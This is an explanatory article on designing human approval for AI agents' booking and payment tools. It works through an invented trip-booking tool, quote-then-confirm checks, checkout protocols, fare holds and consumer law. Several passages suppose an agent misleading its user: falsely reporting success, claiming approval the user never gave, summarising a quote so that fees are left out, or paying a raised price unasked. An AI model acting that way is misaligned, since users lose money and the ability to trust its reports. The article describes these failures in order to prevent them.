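# Separate approval of the steps inside AI agents' booking and checkout tools

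## What a bundled booking or checkout tool does in one call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents can search for flights, reserve hotel rooms, fill shopping baskets and pay by using tools, which are functions that an airline, a shop or a travel site makes available to the model. Some tools do one small thing, such as looking up a fare. A *bundled tool* carries out several steps with different consequences in a single call. For example, it might read personal data, pay a merchant and send a message before it returns an answer.

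The systems that run agents usually ask a person for consent before a tool starts, and don't ask again until it has finished. With a bundled tool, the person therefore has to approve every step at once. The alternative is *staged approval*, in which the person consents to steps of a transaction separately, before each takes effect. This applies to each *consequential step*, meaning one that spends money, commits the user, discloses personal data or sends something to a third party, but not to steps like looking up a timetable.

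### How a tool call works, and where the question comes

A language model produces text, so it cannot charge a card itself. To use a tool, it writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The *runtime*, the software that runs the agent and passes its tool calls to outside services, has the tool carry out the request and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to outside services, and the *Tools* page (2026) of its specification sets out a format for this exchange. A call consists mainly of the tool's name and its arguments, such as `get_weather` with the location "New York".

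*Approval*, a person's consent to a step, normally comes after the model has produced the request and before the tool runs. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, supplies a component that checks the model's output for tool calls and pauses when it finds one on the developer's list. A reviewer then sees the tool's name and arguments, and can approve the call, edit the arguments, reject the call or answer in the tool's place. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes much the same sequence, in which a developer marks a tool such as `cancel_order` as needing approval, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and the application resumes the run once it has a decision. In ChatGPT's developer mode, which is for connecting outside tools, any action that changes something requires confirmation by default, and the user can inspect the call's full inputs,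 according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the inputs before sending them. It does not require any particular way of involving the user.

Runtimes also need a way to tell which calls to ask the user about. Many rely on four yes-or-no labels that a supplier can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. In a March blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stress that these labels are hints, which a runtime should distrust unless it trusts the supplier. They add that no runtime using the protocol yet displays the labels in its approval prompts. Bundled tools pose a further problem because the supplier sets the labels once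 for the whole tool, so a call that looks up a name and then spends several hundred dollars has one set of labels for both steps.

Some designs let a tool pause for the user after the call has started. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a supplier's server request information from the user while it is still processing a call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes approvals at two layers, one on an agent that serves as a tool and another on the tools inside it. In both cases, someone has to build the pause into the tool, because an ordinary function runs from start to finish without one.

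### An invented example: `book_trip`

Consider a tool called `book_trip`. The tool, its prices and its cancellation fees are all invented. A traveller has stored a profile with a travel company, and the company lets agents arrange short visits through a single call. The agent supplies the traveller's account number, a city, two dates and the email address of the person hosting the visit. The tool then does the following, in this order:

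| Step | What it changes | Who sees it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the profile and passport number | Nothing | The travel company, which already holds the data | There is nothing to undo |
| 2. Buys a flight for $420 | The traveller owns a ticket and owes the fare; the airline has the passport number | The airline and the card's bank | The purchase, at a cost of $200 once the airline has issued the ticket; the disclosure, never |
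| 3. Books a hotel for $300 | The traveller has a room and owes the price | The hotel and the card's bank | Yes, at a cost of $50 |
| 4. Emails the host | A message with the travel plans reaches the host | The host | Never, though the tool could delay sending it |

The trip costs $720. A traveller who cancels everything afterwards loses $250 of that, and the host still has an email announcing the visit.

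The last column follows a classification from *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar holiday booking as an example. *Atomix* sorts effects by whether a later action can undo them and whether the software can delay them. Some effects, such as an edit to a file, can be undone free of charge. A *hold*, a temporary reservation that lapses unless someone confirms it, can also belong in this class if the seller charges nothing for it, but `book_trip` never makes one. Other effects, like the flight and the hotel, can be undone at a cost. The software can delay a third class of effects, such as writing to a local file, and then apply or discard them. The last class is effects that nobody can undo, and the only protection is to keep them from happening until everything else is certain. The email belongs in this class because it can't be recalled once sent. Since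 it is easy to delay, the useful moment for a decision is just before it goes out.

These classes have two limits. A step can change class partway through, as the example's flight does when the airline issues the ticket and the fee begins to apply. Undoing a step also does not take back the information it shared. A hotel that accepts a cancellation has still seen the traveller's name and dates, and the airline has still received the passport number.

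A step *commits* when it becomes final or when only a new action can reverse it. In `book_trip`, the flight purchase commits when the airline issues the ticket, the hotel booking when the hotel confirms the room, and the email when it leaves the server. A refund is a new transaction with its own terms, and the airline or hotel may be slow to complete it, so it does not change when the original purchase or booking committed. All the steps commit during the call, after the usual approval.

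### One question is too few, and twelve are too many

When the runtime asks the traveller to approve `book_trip`, most of what the traveller would want to know does not exist yet. The prompt can show the account number, the city, the dates and the host's address. The tool has not searched for a flight, so there is no fare, and no cancellation terms, which come with the fare. The email's text depends on both bookings, and the tool writes it last.

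A traveller who approves is therefore agreeing to a destination and dates, and trusting the tool with the rest. The same prompt would appear if the only remaining flight cost $1,900 and was non-refundable. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) state in *Cordon* that, in general, a safeguard cannot reliably allow an acceptable course of events and block an unacceptable one if the two look identical to it.

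Better review software does not solve this. LangChain lets reviewers edit a call's arguments, so the traveller could correct a date but not the wording of an email that has not been written yet. LangChain also lets developers pause only calls whose arguments meet a condition, but a rule such as "ask about anything above $500" cannot work when the price is not an argument. The travel company could add a maximum price to the inputs, which would help with the fare but not with the cancellation terms or the email.

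Refusing also applies to every step at once, so a traveller who likes the trip but would rather write to the host personally has to reject the whole call. In ChatGPT's developer mode, OpenAI lets users save their choice for a tool for the rest of a conversation. For `book_trip`, a saved approval would also cover the next trip, at whatever price the tool found.

Splitting up the tool to fix this can produce too many approval prompts. Suppose the travel company exposes each of its internal functions as a separate tool. The agent now calls `get_profile`, `get_passport`, `search_flights`, `get_fare_rules`, `price_fare`, `create_order`, `pay_order`, `search_hotels`, `get_hotel_terms`, `book_hotel`, `draft_email` and `send_email`. These twelve calls could produce twelve prompts, because ChatGPT's developer mode treats any tool without a read-only label as one that changes something, and the maintainers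 of the Model Context Protocol report that many suppliers attach no labels. The seventh and tenth calls spend the money, but their prompts have the same form as a request to look up baggage rules.

Accurate labels would remove the seven questions about calls that only read. One of those calls is `get_passport`. It changes nothing, so the supplier would be right to label it read-only, but none of the four labels marks private data. The runtime would therefore let a passport number pass to the model without a question.

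### Why suppliers bundle

Suppliers have good reasons for bundling, mainly that models make mistakes when they have to string many calls together. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to consider a single `schedule_event` tool, which finds a free time and creates the event, instead of separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and every intermediate result counts towards that limit. Bundling gives the model less to read and fewer chances to make mistakes. Anthropic supports its advice with tests on its own tools, but the published results compare whole sets of tools before and after many changes, so they do not isolate the effect of bundling.

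Sam Partee of Arcade.dev, a company that builds tools for agents, makes the case more forcefully in a talk summarised in the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem*. He argues that agents, unlike programmers, don't reliably know which function to call first or keep track of what has happened so far. He says multiple benchmarks show failure rates above 50% once a task needs six or more calls in a row. The summary does not identify the benchmarks, and Partee's company sells tools meant to fix the problem, so the figure deserves some caution. The arithmetic is plausible, though. If each call succeeds 89% of the time and errors are independent, six calls in a row succeed about half the time, and twelve about a quarter.

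The best measurement of bundling's effects comes from *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded agents working on two sets of test tasks, found recurring sequences of calls, and combined these into single tools that run without calling the model between steps. In one set, VisualWebArena, agents use simulated websites, including a shop. The other, AppWorld, simulates nine applications such as Gmail and Spotify. With the combined tools available, two models from 2025 needed 5.6% to 11.9% fewer rounds of model output, and the tests cost 4.2% to 15% less to run. Success rates rose by up to 4.2 percentage points but fell slightly in one of the four main combinations of model and test set, which the researchers attribute to chance.

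These gains are real but modest. In AppWorld, all five combined tools were login routines. In VisualWebArena, the combined tools covered patterns such as searching a site and submitting a form. Few people would want to approve a login in five parts, and the AppWorld gains did not depend on including a payment in the same call. The experiment provides good evidence for bundling routine steps but little evidence about bundling consequential ones.

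The argument about order applies more directly to purchases. When the supplier's code runs the steps, the supplier can guarantee their order. `book_trip` books the hotel only after the airline has issued the ticket, and emails the host only after both bookings exist. When each step is a separate tool, the order depends on the model, which might email the host first and then find that the flight has sold out. Bundling can also protect privacy. `book_trip` passes the passport number from the travel company to the airline without sending it to the model, whereas `get_passport` would return it to the model as text.

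The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that people who build autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment where its mistakes do little damage. Sandboxing is reasonable for code and files, but it does not help much with a purchase, because the booking takes effect in the airline's system, outside the sandbox.

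OpenAI's *Define tools* tries to address both concerns by telling developers to group operations that form one coherent action, and to split them when they differ in permissions, safety risks or confirmation requirements. These two instructions can conflict for a tool like `book_trip`. The traveller sees a trip as one coherent action, but its steps differ in what they cost to reverse, who learns about them and whether anyone would want to be asked first.

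### Four approaches and two disputes

There are four main ways to give the traveller a better moment to decide. A supplier can split the tool into separate calls, as checkout protocols for agents also do. One call returns a *quote*, which states the items, total price and terms without committing anyone to buy, and a later call accepts it. The airline and the hotel can make their bookings depend on each other, either by holding both until each is ready or by cancelling the first if the second fails. The runtime can leave the tools unchanged and delay their effects until the whole task has passed its checks, as the research systems Atomix and Cordon do for effects that can be delayed. Finally, the traveller can sign a single *mandate*, a digital record of what the agent may buy and pay, which the other parties to the purchase can verify.

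These approaches differ on whether people catch more errors when software prompts them more often or just get used to saying yes. They also differ on whether the agent's runtime or the tool that takes the payment should enforce the pause.

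## Splitting the call: a quote first, then a confirmation

With `book_trip`, the traveller has to decide before there is a price. The supplier can fix this by ending the first call after the price is set but before anyone pays. In the invented example, the travel company would replace the booking steps with two tools. `quote_trip` finds a flight and a hotel and returns a quote. `confirm_trip` then either buys what the quote describes, at the quoted price and terms, or buys nothing. A similar pair, `draft_message` and `send_message`, handles the email to the host.

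This design keeps most of what suppliers like about bundling. The agent makes four calls instead of twelve, and only `confirm_trip` and `send_message` need approval. Inside `confirm_trip`, the company's code still controls the order of the steps and keeps the passport number from the model. The extra calls do make failure more likely. If each call succeeds 89% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, four in a row succeed about 63% of the time.

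Existing review software also works better after the split. The company can truthfully label `quote_trip` as read-only, and the runtime can ask for approval only before `confirm_trip`. The total is now an input to `confirm_trip`, so a developer's rule such as "ask about anything above $500" can check it.

### What the two calls contain

`quote_trip` returns the first six fields below. The agent's runtime sends them back with the last two when it calls `confirm_trip`.

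| Field | Invented example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Quote number | Q-1187 | Travel company |
| Items | Return flight, $420; hotel, $300 | Travel company |
| Total | $720 | Travel company |
| Terms | Cancelling costs $200 for the flight after ticketing and $50 for the hotel; the airline can change its fare until it issues the ticket; the airline receives the passport number | Travel company |
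| Expiry | 3:30 p.m. today | Travel company |
| Fingerprint | 9c41e7 | Travel company |
| Proof of approval | A record that the traveller accepted fingerprint 9c41e7 at 3:12 p.m. | The software that asked the traveller |
| Idempotency key | trip-58af | Runtime |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the rest of the quote (real codes are much longer than the one here). Changing one digit of the price produces a different code, so an approval that includes the fingerprint applies only to this exact offer. The proof of approval has to come from the software that showed the traveller the question, because a model could write "the user agreed" when the traveller hadn't. The idempotency key is a unique label on the request that lets the travel company recognise a retry and avoid booking the trip twice.

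Before it spends anything, `confirm_trip` makes these checks in order:

1. Has a request with this key already arrived? If it had the same contents, return the earlier answer and stop. If the contents differ, refuse.
2. Does the quote exist, belong to this traveller's account and remain unused?
3. Is it still before the expiry time?
4. Do the total and the fingerprint match the company's own copy of the quote?
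5. Is the proof of approval genuine, and does it name the same fingerprint?
6. Do the airline and the hotel still offer these items at these prices and on these terms?

The fare can still change in the second between the last check and the purchase. The purchase request should therefore state the price of $420, so that the airline refuses the sale at any other price.

### Three failures

Suppose the fare rises to $455 while the traveller is reading the quote. The company hasn't reserved a seat (the next section covers holds, which would help here), so the old fare is no longer available. `confirm_trip` rejects the call and returns a new quote for $755 with its own number and fingerprint. The agent can't reuse the earlier approval, because that approval is tied to the old fingerprint. The traveller sees the $35 increase and decides again, whereas `book_trip` would have charged it without asking.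 The company could instead absorb the $35 and honour the original price, but it can't charge $755 on an approval for $720. If the fare falls, few people would object to paying less, but a cheaper ticket may have worse cancellation terms, so the company should skip the second approval only if everything except the price is the same.

In the second failure, the traveller goes to lunch and approves at 3:40 p.m., ten minutes after the quote expired. `confirm_trip` rejects the expired quote, and the agent has to fetch another. The traveller must then approve again, even if nothing has changed. A longer expiry would reduce these repeats but give the airline more time to change the fare.

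In the third and most dangerous failure, `confirm_trip` buys the flight and the hotel, but the connection drops before the reply reaches the agent, so the agent doesn't know whether the purchase went through. If the runtime repeats the request with the same key, the company returns the saved confirmation and charges nothing more. The runtime should create and store this key itself, because the model may generate a new one when it retries. Even with a new key, the company would see that the quote had already been used.

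The order of the checks matters here. If `confirm_trip` checked the expiry time first, a retry at 3:35 p.m. would return "expired". The agent would then fetch a new quote and ask the traveller to buy a trip they already own.

Real checkout systems have similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells merchants to show before launch that repeating a request with the same key returns the same result, and that reusing the key with different contents produces a conflict error.

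### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's checkout session

Two open standards already let agents buy from shops in roughly this way. One is the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The version of the specification that Stripe links to is dated 17 April 2026. The protocol's counterpart to a quote is a *checkout session*, a record on the seller's server that the agent can create, update, complete or cancel.

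The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout lifecycle* describes five states. A session starts as `not_ready_for_payment` if it lacks something, such as a choice of delivery. Once the seller has everything it needs, the session becomes `ready_for_payment`. When payment processing begins, the session moves to `in_progress` and the seller locks it. A successful payment makes it `completed`, while a failed one can return it to `ready_for_payment`. Any unfinished session can also move to `canceled`, which is permanent.

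OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, written for shops that sell through ChatGPT, gives an example in which a buyer chooses a $3.00 item and enters an address. The shop returns 30 cents of tax, $1.00 for standard delivery and a total of $4.30, and the session is `ready_for_payment`. The buyer then switches to express delivery, which raises the total to $8.30, but the session stays `ready_for_payment`. The shop sends back the full basket after each change, so the software can always show the current total.

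The example also shows a difference from `confirm_trip`. `ready_for_payment` means that the seller has enough information to take payment, whether or not the buyer has agreed to anything. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout*, the request to complete a session carries payment details and optionally the buyer's details, but it has no field for the total that the buyer approved or for a fingerprint of the basket. The seller therefore can't tell from the request alone whether the buyer agreed to $4.30 or $8.30.

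In ChatGPT, the user approved a purchase by clicking "Buy" in OpenAI's own software. The payment token, a substitute for the card details, also gave some protection. OpenAI said at the 2025 launch that the token would work only for specific amounts and merchants. A later section covers these tokens.

The protocol does guard against paying twice. If an agent tries to complete a session that has already finished, the seller returns a conflict error. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's documentation lists an idempotency key as optional, though OpenAI sends one with every request. In the payment company Adyen's version of the sequence, the agent's side obtains a single-use payment token after the last update and before completion.

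Few shoppers used this in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it as Instant Checkout in September 2025 for purchases from US Etsy sellers, with Shopify merchants due to follow, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not been flexible enough, and that merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform with product images* reports that OpenAI had also needed to connect some merchants manually.

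These accounts attribute the retreat to flexibility for merchants and slow adoption, not to the separation of quote and payment. But Instant Checkout had so few sellers that it provides little evidence that the design works at scale. TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered the feature to approved partners after the announcement. Lumar, a company that scans websites for compatibility with agents, describes the protocol on its *ACP* page as receding and surviving mainly as payment infrastructure.

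OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay on shops' websites. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network issues the token that the agent needs to pay only after this approval. The initial release is limited to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* notes that an approved payment doesn't guarantee an order, so buyers should still look for the shop's confirmation.

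### The Universal Commerce Protocol

The other standard is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Shopify and other retailers. It also uses a checkout session, but gives the seller an explicit way to send the buyer a question. UCP's *Checkout Capability*, in its working draft, defines six states:

| State | What it means | What the agent's software does next |
|---|---|---|
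| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong | Corrects it and updates the session |
| `requires_escalation` | The seller needs the buyer in person | Sends the buyer to a web address from the seller |
| `ready_for_complete` | The seller has everything it needs | Asks the seller to complete the order |
| `complete_in_progress` | The seller has accepted that request and is processing it | Waits and checks the state |
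| `completed` | The order exists | Shows the confirmation |
| `canceled` | The session is invalid or has expired | Starts again if the buyer still wants to buy |

A seller can move a session to `requires_escalation` for two reasons. The signal `requires_buyer_input` means the seller needs information it can't collect through the agent, such as a delivery slot. `requires_buyer_review` means the order is complete, but a policy or regulation requires the buyer to review and approve it. UCP's examples are a customer's first purchase and an order above $500. If the travel company used the same threshold, the $720 trip would trigger a review, and the traveller would finish booking on the company's own page.

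Once the seller accepts a request to complete the order, the draft forbids the agent's software from starting another update. If it does, the seller must leave the session unchanged and return an error. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one basket and swapping in another while the payment goes through. A cancellation that arrives while the seller is finishing the order may also be too late, so the software has to treat the order as live until the seller reports otherwise. An earlier release of UCP has the same six states but describes `complete_in_progress` only as the seller processing the request, so a shop built to that release may not enforce the ban on updates.

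The draft is also stricter than `confirm_trip` about lost replies. The agent's software should first ask the seller for the session's current state, and it may repeat the original request only if the answer doesn't show whether the purchase went through. The repeat must be identical and use the same idempotency key. Sessions last six hours unless the seller sets another time.

An agent cannot place an order by itself, even when the session is complete. It can fill the basket and choose the delivery address, but it must then hand over to what UCP calls "a trusted and deterministic UI", where the user reviews the details and places the order. *Deterministic* here means that ordinary software displays the order the same way every time, with no model composing the text. This handover is required unless the seller and agent support signed mandates, which a later section describes.

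### One call that pauses and asks

A supplier can also keep one tool and have it stop partway through. Base, a blockchain network that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, does this for agents that move digital money. When an agent asks to send or swap funds, the tool returns a web link and a request number, but no funds move yet. The user opens the link and approves the request in their Base account. The agent then looks up the result with the request number and should report success only if the lookup confirms it. Base warns developers about agents that announce success when the user may not have approved yet.

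This works with almost any runtime, because the link arrives as an ordinary tool result. `book_trip` could do the same by finding the flight and hotel, returning a link to a page with the $720 total, and buying only after the traveller approves there. The model can't skip the pause, because the approval happens outside the conversation and the purchase depends on it.

The Model Context Protocol's more formal way to ask questions during a call is *elicitation*. The November 2025 version offers two modes. In form mode, the runtime displays a few questions and returns the answers, and the user can accept, decline or dismiss the request. Servers must not use forms to collect passwords or payment credentials. For those they use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page that neither the runtime nor the model can read. An acceptance in URL mode means only that the user agreed to open the page,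 so the server has to find out separately whether they finished. Elicitation works only with runtimes that support it, so a supplier who relies on it needs a fallback for the others.

The two designs conflict on how to handle links. Base tells agents that can run commands on the user's computer to open the approval page automatically, and to label the link "Approve Transaction" instead of showing the address. The Model Context Protocol requires the runtime to show the full address and get consent before opening it. The protocol's rule is safer, because a malicious tool could send the user to a convincing fake approval page, and the address may be the only visible sign that it is fake.

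A pausing tool has to store the flight, the hotel, the prices and the terms while it waits for an answer. The fare can still change during that time, so the tool needs the same expiry and price checks as `confirm_trip`. However, it usually doesn't give the agent a quote to use elsewhere. An agent with quotes from three travel companies can compare them and show the traveller the best one, whereas three pausing tools would present three approval pages. Pausing suits simple actions like sending money to a known recipient, where there is nothing to compare. For a trip or a large purchase, a separate quote is more useful.

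### Drafting a message before sending it

Messages need the same split, because the email to the host can't be written until `confirm_trip` has finished. `draft_message` then produces the text, and the traveller reads it before `send_message` delivers it. The traveller can reject the email and still keep the trip.

The fingerprint should cover the recipients, subject and attachments as well as the text. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a message to the host and send it to a whole mailing list. The sending step also has to reject new content. Gmail's programming interface, for example, has separate operations for creating and sending a draft, but the sending operation can accept a replacement message. If a developer asks for approval of the draft and then allows any call to the sending operation, the recipient may get text that nobody approved.

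An approved draft can also go out of date. If the airline moves the flight before the software sends the message, the text is wrong even though nobody has altered it. The software should record which booking the draft describes and ask for approval again if that booking changes.

### Getting a quote before giving a name

Splitting the tool also lets the traveller withhold personal data until it is needed. `quote_trip` can search with a city, two dates and the number of travellers. The airline doesn't need the passport number to quote a fare, so the company can wait to send it until `confirm_trip` runs. The quote's terms list the passport number as something the airline will receive, so the traveller agrees to the disclosure and the purchase together.

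Checkout standards allow similar staging. In OpenAI's specification, a session can begin with only a list of items, without the buyer's name or address. UCP recommends starting with coarse information such as a country or postal code and adding detail as the purchase progresses.

It also lets the seller quote a discount before the buyer has proved eligibility. In one example, the agent claims that the buyer is a student, and the seller provisionally takes 10% off. The claim must not identify the buyer. The seller asks for verification before the order can go ahead. If the proof fails or the buyer declines to provide it, the agent can drop the claim and the seller recalculates the price.

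This approach is limited for physical goods. Delivery charges and sales tax often depend on the address, so a seller may be unable to give an exact total without it. A postal code may be enough for a close estimate, but someone who wants a final price before approving the purchase may have to give the full address first. For these purchases, sharing the address needs its own approval before the quote.

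Companies don't always stage disclosure this carefully. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it said users would confirm each step and merchants would receive only the information an order required, with the user's permission. But with ChatGPT Wallet, the agent automatically shares the user's shipping address and contact information with the merchant, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. The security check protects the user's money but doesn't let the user decide separately whether to share the address.

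### Existing law on reviewing and correcting orders

Lawmakers have required something like quote-then-confirm from online sellers for more than two decades. In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under Section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, can avoid the transaction if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must notify the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The seller can't remove this right by contract. The official commentary suggests a confirmation screen to protect sellers.

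Article 11 of the EU's 2000 E-Commerce Directive requires sellers to give customers an effective way to find and correct input errors before they place an order. The seller must then acknowledge the order without undue delay. Businesses can waive these rules in contracts with each other, but not in contracts with consumers.

Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011) requires the seller to display the main characteristics of the product and the total price, clearly and prominently, directly before a consumer places an order that they must pay for. The consumer must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay. An order button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. If the seller breaks the acknowledgement or button rule, the consumer isn't bound by the order. Much of the directive doesn't apply to passenger transport or package holidays,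 but Article 8(2) applies to both.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered this rule in a case about a hotel booking made with a button that read "complete booking" in German. It held that only the words on the button count when deciding whether the customer knew they had to pay. Many runtimes ask for approval of a tool call with a generic button such as "Allow", which doesn't mention payment. If a seller relies on a button like that, the customer could owe nothing.

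These laws support the design, but how they apply to AI agents is unsettled. Section 10 protects against an error "made by the individual". If the traveller asked for one room and the agent ordered ten, it is unclear whether the traveller made the error. Similarly, the European texts require the consumer to see and acknowledge certain things, but if an agent presses the button alone, the consumer may have seen nothing. Requiring proof in `confirm_trip` that the traveller approved the quote avoids much of this uncertainty, as long as the traveller saw the price and terms.

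### When the agent's summary differs from the quote

A serious objection to quote-then-confirm is that the buyer usually gets the quote through the agent. The travel company may return a correct quote, and the model may then write "I found a trip for about $700 that you can cancel". If the traveller says yes, the fingerprint matches and every check passes, even though the model's message left out $250 in cancellation fees. The fingerprint proves which quote the approval refers to, but it can't prove what the traveller saw on the screen.

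The approval should not include text written by the model. The agent can discuss the options in its own words, but when it is time to decide, ordinary software should take the items, total and terms directly from the seller's data and display them. UCP requires the agent's software to show every main line of the seller's bill in the seller's order, without filtering or combining them, and forbids it from substituting its own total. In one of the protocol's examples, goods worth $49.99 come to $59.92 after fees and tax. A model might describe that as "a $50 order", but the checkout screen has to show each charge. If the lines don't add up to the seller's total, the software must not complete the purchase on its own.

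Certain warnings get similar protection. If a seller marks an allergy notice as a required disclosure, the software must display it beside the relevant item and can't let the buyer dismiss it. Software that can't meet this requirement has to send the buyer to the seller's own page.

These rules still depend on the agent's software following them, because the seller can't see the buyer's screen. Sellers who don't trust that software can host the approval page themselves, as `requires_buyer_review` allows. The buyer then has to leave the conversation and use a different page for each shop, but the seller knows what the page contained. That is probably worth the inconvenience for a $720 trip with steep cancellation fees, but probably not for a $4.30 order.

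An accurate display can't correct a mistake the agent made earlier. If the traveller asked to fly on Thursday and the agent requested Friday, the quote, the fingerprint and the approval page will all be for Friday, and the traveller has to notice the mistake.

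## Reserving before paying: fare holds and card authorisations

In the earlier example, the fare rose from $420 to $455 while the traveller was reading the quote, because the airline could keep selling the seat. Travel companies and shops already have two ways to pause a purchase without losing it. A *fare hold* takes a seat off sale for a while, sometimes at a fixed price, before anyone pays. This protects the buyer, who might otherwise lose the seat or the price. In a *card authorisation*, the issuing bank agrees to set money aside for a merchant but doesn't transfer it yet, so the seller is protected from issuing a ticket and then finding that the card can't cover it.

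Fare holds and card authorisations both let an agent pause before payment, but a hold usually requires the traveller's name, and an authorisation reduces what the traveller can spend elsewhere.

### What a fare hold reserves

Duffel sells software that travel companies use to search for and book flights. Its *Holding Orders and Paying Later* gives the example of an employee who holds a seat while waiting for a manager to approve the trip. The situation is similar when an AI agent books for a traveller, except that the traveller gives the approval.

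Each flight offer in Duffel's system shows whether the airline wants payment immediately. If it doesn't, the travel company can create an order of the type `hold`, which contains the passenger's details but no payment. The airline reserves the space, and the company pays later. Two times then matter:

- `payment_required_by` is the deadline for payment. If nobody has paid by then, the airline releases the seat.
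- `price_guarantee_expires_at` is the time until which the airline keeps the price fixed. If this field is empty, the airline has reserved a seat but can still change what it costs.

According to Duffel, some airlines guarantee only the space, while others also guarantee the price. The price guarantee can end well before the payment deadline. In Duffel's sample order, the guarantee ends on 1 June and payment is due by 20 June, so the passenger has a space without a fixed price for nineteen days. Once the guarantee ends, the airline may set a new price, with or without a new guarantee.

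A price guarantee would have protected the traveller from the rise to $455, while a hold on the space alone would have kept the seat but left the traveller to decide whether it was worth $455. An approval page should therefore show when the hold and the price guarantee each expire, since "your seat is reserved until Friday" is misleading if the price is only good until tonight. Duffel's sample times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so a guarantee that runs to the last second of 1 June ends at 7:59 p.m. in New York. Ordinary software should convert these times, not the model.

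A hold also requires more personal data than a quote. The sample request includes the passenger's name, title, gender, date of birth, email address and phone number, none of which `quote_trip` needed. A hold is therefore a consequential step, even if it is free and lapses by itself. If `quote_trip` placed holds, the travel company couldn't truthfully label it as read-only. A separate `hold_trip` tool would keep the labels accurate. Asking before every free hold could bring back the excessive prompts that the split was meant to avoid, so a traveller might sensibly give permission once for free holds and decide on each payment individually.

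Holds can be inflexible. Travelport's *Hold Booking and Defer Payment*, which covers another booking system, states that Travelport cannot modify a hold booking, so an agent that entered the wrong date would need to make a new one. Travelport also lets travellers choose a paid seat on Delta and pay later, unless the booking also includes certain other airlines, such as United. An agent may therefore be able to reserve some parts of a trip but have to buy others immediately.

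### Paying for a held seat

To pay for a held order, the travel company sends Duffel the order number, the amount and the currency. Duffel rejects the payment with a `price_changed` error if the amount is out of date. This resembles the price check in `confirm_trip`, but it protects the traveller only if the company sends the amount the traveller approved.

An agent can easily break that condition by following Duffel's advice to developers, which is to retrieve the latest price before paying and again if they get the error. The advice is sensible for a website where a person sees the new price before clicking. But an agent that followed it without asking anyone would retrieve $455, send $455 and complete the purchase, even though the traveller had approved only $420. The runtime therefore has to store the approved amount, compare it with the latest price and ask the traveller again if the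 price has gone up. It can't look up the old price later, because Duffel doesn't provide a history of an order's prices.

The choice of card can also affect the final price. Duffel's *Getting An Accurate Price Before Booking* tells developers to attach a payment method to an unpaid hold to see that price. The traveller should therefore choose how to pay before approving the total.

Flight times can also change during a hold. Duffel doesn't notify the company about changes to an order until someone has paid for it, but an attempt to pay for a changed flight produces a `schedule_changed` error. A traveller who approved a 9 a.m. departure therefore won't pay for one at 6 a.m., but may not hear about the change until the payment fails.

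While a Duffel order is on hold and unpaid, its `awaiting_payment` field is true. The field becomes false when the company pays, but also when the deadline passes and the airline releases the seat. An agent that checked only this field might report that the flight was booked when the hold had actually expired. Duffel recommends also checking that the order contains travel documents, such as an electronic ticket.

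Duffel also warns that even if its server returns an internal error, the payment may have gone through at the airline, so the runtime needs to treat that error as cautiously as a lost reply.

### The 24-hour rule in the United States

For at least 24 hours after someone makes a reservation, US regulations require the airline either to hold it at the quoted fare without payment or to allow cancellation without penalty. The airline chooses which of the two to offer. The rule, 14 CFR 259.5(b)(4) in the eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, applies only to reservations made a week or more before departure.

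The choice matters a lot for staged approval because it determines what happens if the traveller does nothing. A hold lapses and nobody pays, but with free cancellation the traveller owns a ticket. An agent that relies on free cancellation to buy first and ask later therefore buys the ticket without prior approval, and spends $420 that the traveller may have to wait to get back.

Free cancellation works better as a second chance after an approved purchase. If the traveller noticed the earlier mix-up between Thursday and Friday only when the confirmation arrived, they could cancel within the window and recover the full fare. The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013) requires the airline to offer the refund in the original form of payment. However, the traveller would have to buy the Thursday flight at its current price. If a round-trip fare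 depends on buying both directions, the airline can also insist on cancelling both.

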